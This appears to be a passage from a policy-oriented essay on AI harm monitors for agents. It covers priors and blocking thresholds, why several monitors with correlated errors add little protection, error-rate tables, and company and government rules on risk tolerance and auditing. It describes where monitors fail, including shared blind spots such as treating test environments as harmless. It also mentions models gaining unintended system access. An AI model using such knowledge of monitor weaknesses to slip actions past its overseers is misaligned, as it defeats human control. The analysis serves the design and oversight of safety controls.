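Running several monitors that differ only in their priors adds almost no protection. Suppose three monitors weigh the evidence identically but have priors of 1 in 10,000, 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100. With a cost ratio of 1/100, they block at likelihood ratios of about 100, 10 and 1, so each monitor blocks every command that a more lenient one blocks. If any one of them can stop a command, the group behaves like the strictest monitor. If the majority decides, it behaves like the middle one. Either way, a single monitor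 with that prior would give the same result.

Using several monitors helps when they make different mistakes, and for that they need different evidence, training data or models. The table starts from the error rates of auto mode's full process.

| Arrangement | Dangerous actions allowed | Harmless actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| One monitor | 17% | 0.4% |
| Three monitors with independent errors, any one can block | 0.5% | 1.2% |
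| Three monitors with independent errors, majority vote | 7.7% | 0.005% |
| Three monitors that share a blind spot, any one can block | 10% | Up to 1.2% |

In the last row, each monitor still misses 17% of dangerous actions, but all three miss the same 10%, perhaps because their developers all assumed that nothing in a test environment matters. The group allows about 20 times as many dangerous actions as it would if the errors were independent. Adding more monitors with the same blind spot would barely reduce that number.

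Separately written programs often fail on the same inputs. In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson reported an experiment in which 27 programmers each wrote a program from the same specification. Across a million tests, the programs failed together far more often than they would have if their errors were independent. Language models have a similar problem. In 2025, Elliot Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 models and found that on one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. The larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies. The study used test questions, not dangerous commands, but its results are a reason to doubt that monitors from three companies would make independent errors.

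It would be sensible to combine a shared default prior with a second monitor that uses different data or another model. The second monitor could run alongside the first without needing the power to block every command, and reviewers could examine the cases where the two disagree. As Roth and Tolbert argue, enough recorded outcomes from such cases will show that at least one model is wrong. These disagreements wouldn't reveal a mistake that both monitors make, so reviewers would also need to examine a random sample of commands on which the monitors agree.

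### What companies and governments require now

Current rules mostly cover catastrophic risks from whole models, and they address thresholds in much more detail than priors. The twelve policies that Stelling and colleagues assessed in December 2025 cover dangers such as biological weapons and large cyberattacks. The companies' overall scores ranged from 8% to 34%, with a median of 18%, on 65 criteria taken partly from the nuclear and aviation industries.

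Scores for defining a risk tolerance were lower still. Meta scored highest with 22%, followed by OpenAI with 16% and xAI with 13%, and almost all the others were below 10%. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but doesn't say what probability of such harm it would accept. No company combined severity with probability or published probabilities for its risk scenarios, so an outsider can't infer a prior from these documents.

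The scores measure companies' written policies rather than their practices, and some policies may have improved since the evaluation. The evaluators disclose that they work for SaferAI, which helped write the third-ranked policy. Still, outsiders can't examine a prior that a company keeps private, so they face the same problem as if the company had none.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI goes further. Under Commitment 4, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces, companies must specify criteria for accepting systemic risks, determine whether their model meets them, and use the result to decide whether to proceed. Independent experts appointed by the Commission led the drafting of the code's safety chapter, as they explain in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. Companies can show that they comply with the AI Act by following the code or in another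 way, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026.

The experts let each company choose its own acceptable level of risk. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that the company has to set this level in advance, so it can't relax the criteria just before a release. The levels must also be measurable and based on what the model can do. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* adds that companies must publish summaries of their risk assessments.

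This is a form of pre-registration for the threshold, but it affects the prior only indirectly. A company that rules out any model able to break into a well-defended network has judged both how likely that ability is to lead to harm and how much harm it will tolerate. The published limit combines the two judgments, so an outsider can't separate them. The code also expects companies to estimate risk as well as capability. Those estimates must start from some prior, which the company chooses.

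Six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's SpaceX, which the original signature page lists under its AI business, xAI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers that companies should have: internal controls that monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, an internal team that checks those controls, an external auditor or evaluator who assesses whether the controls work, and an independent board committee that oversees everyone involved. The controls should also ensure that models don't gain access to computer systems in unintended ways, which is close to the job of a harm monitor.

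The accord is voluntary and originally had no deadlines, but the companies have since agreed to some. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists them. By 31 December 2026, each company should form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it should have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to have held a meeting of the board committee. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

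Desai objects that the accord doesn't define who qualifies as an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore meet the same commitment with very different audits. Aswad (2026), in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, questions whether Anthropic's existing approach to independent evaluation will create meaningful oversight. Given the Gujarat experiment, it would be reasonable to ask for auditors that the companies don't choose or pay directly.

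None of the accord's four layers mentions the assumptions behind a risk estimate. The minimum standards due in January would be a natural place to require a written prior for each harm monitor, with the prior's source, version and expiry date. Under the current commitments, a company could meet every deadline without telling its auditor how often it expects its agents to do harm.
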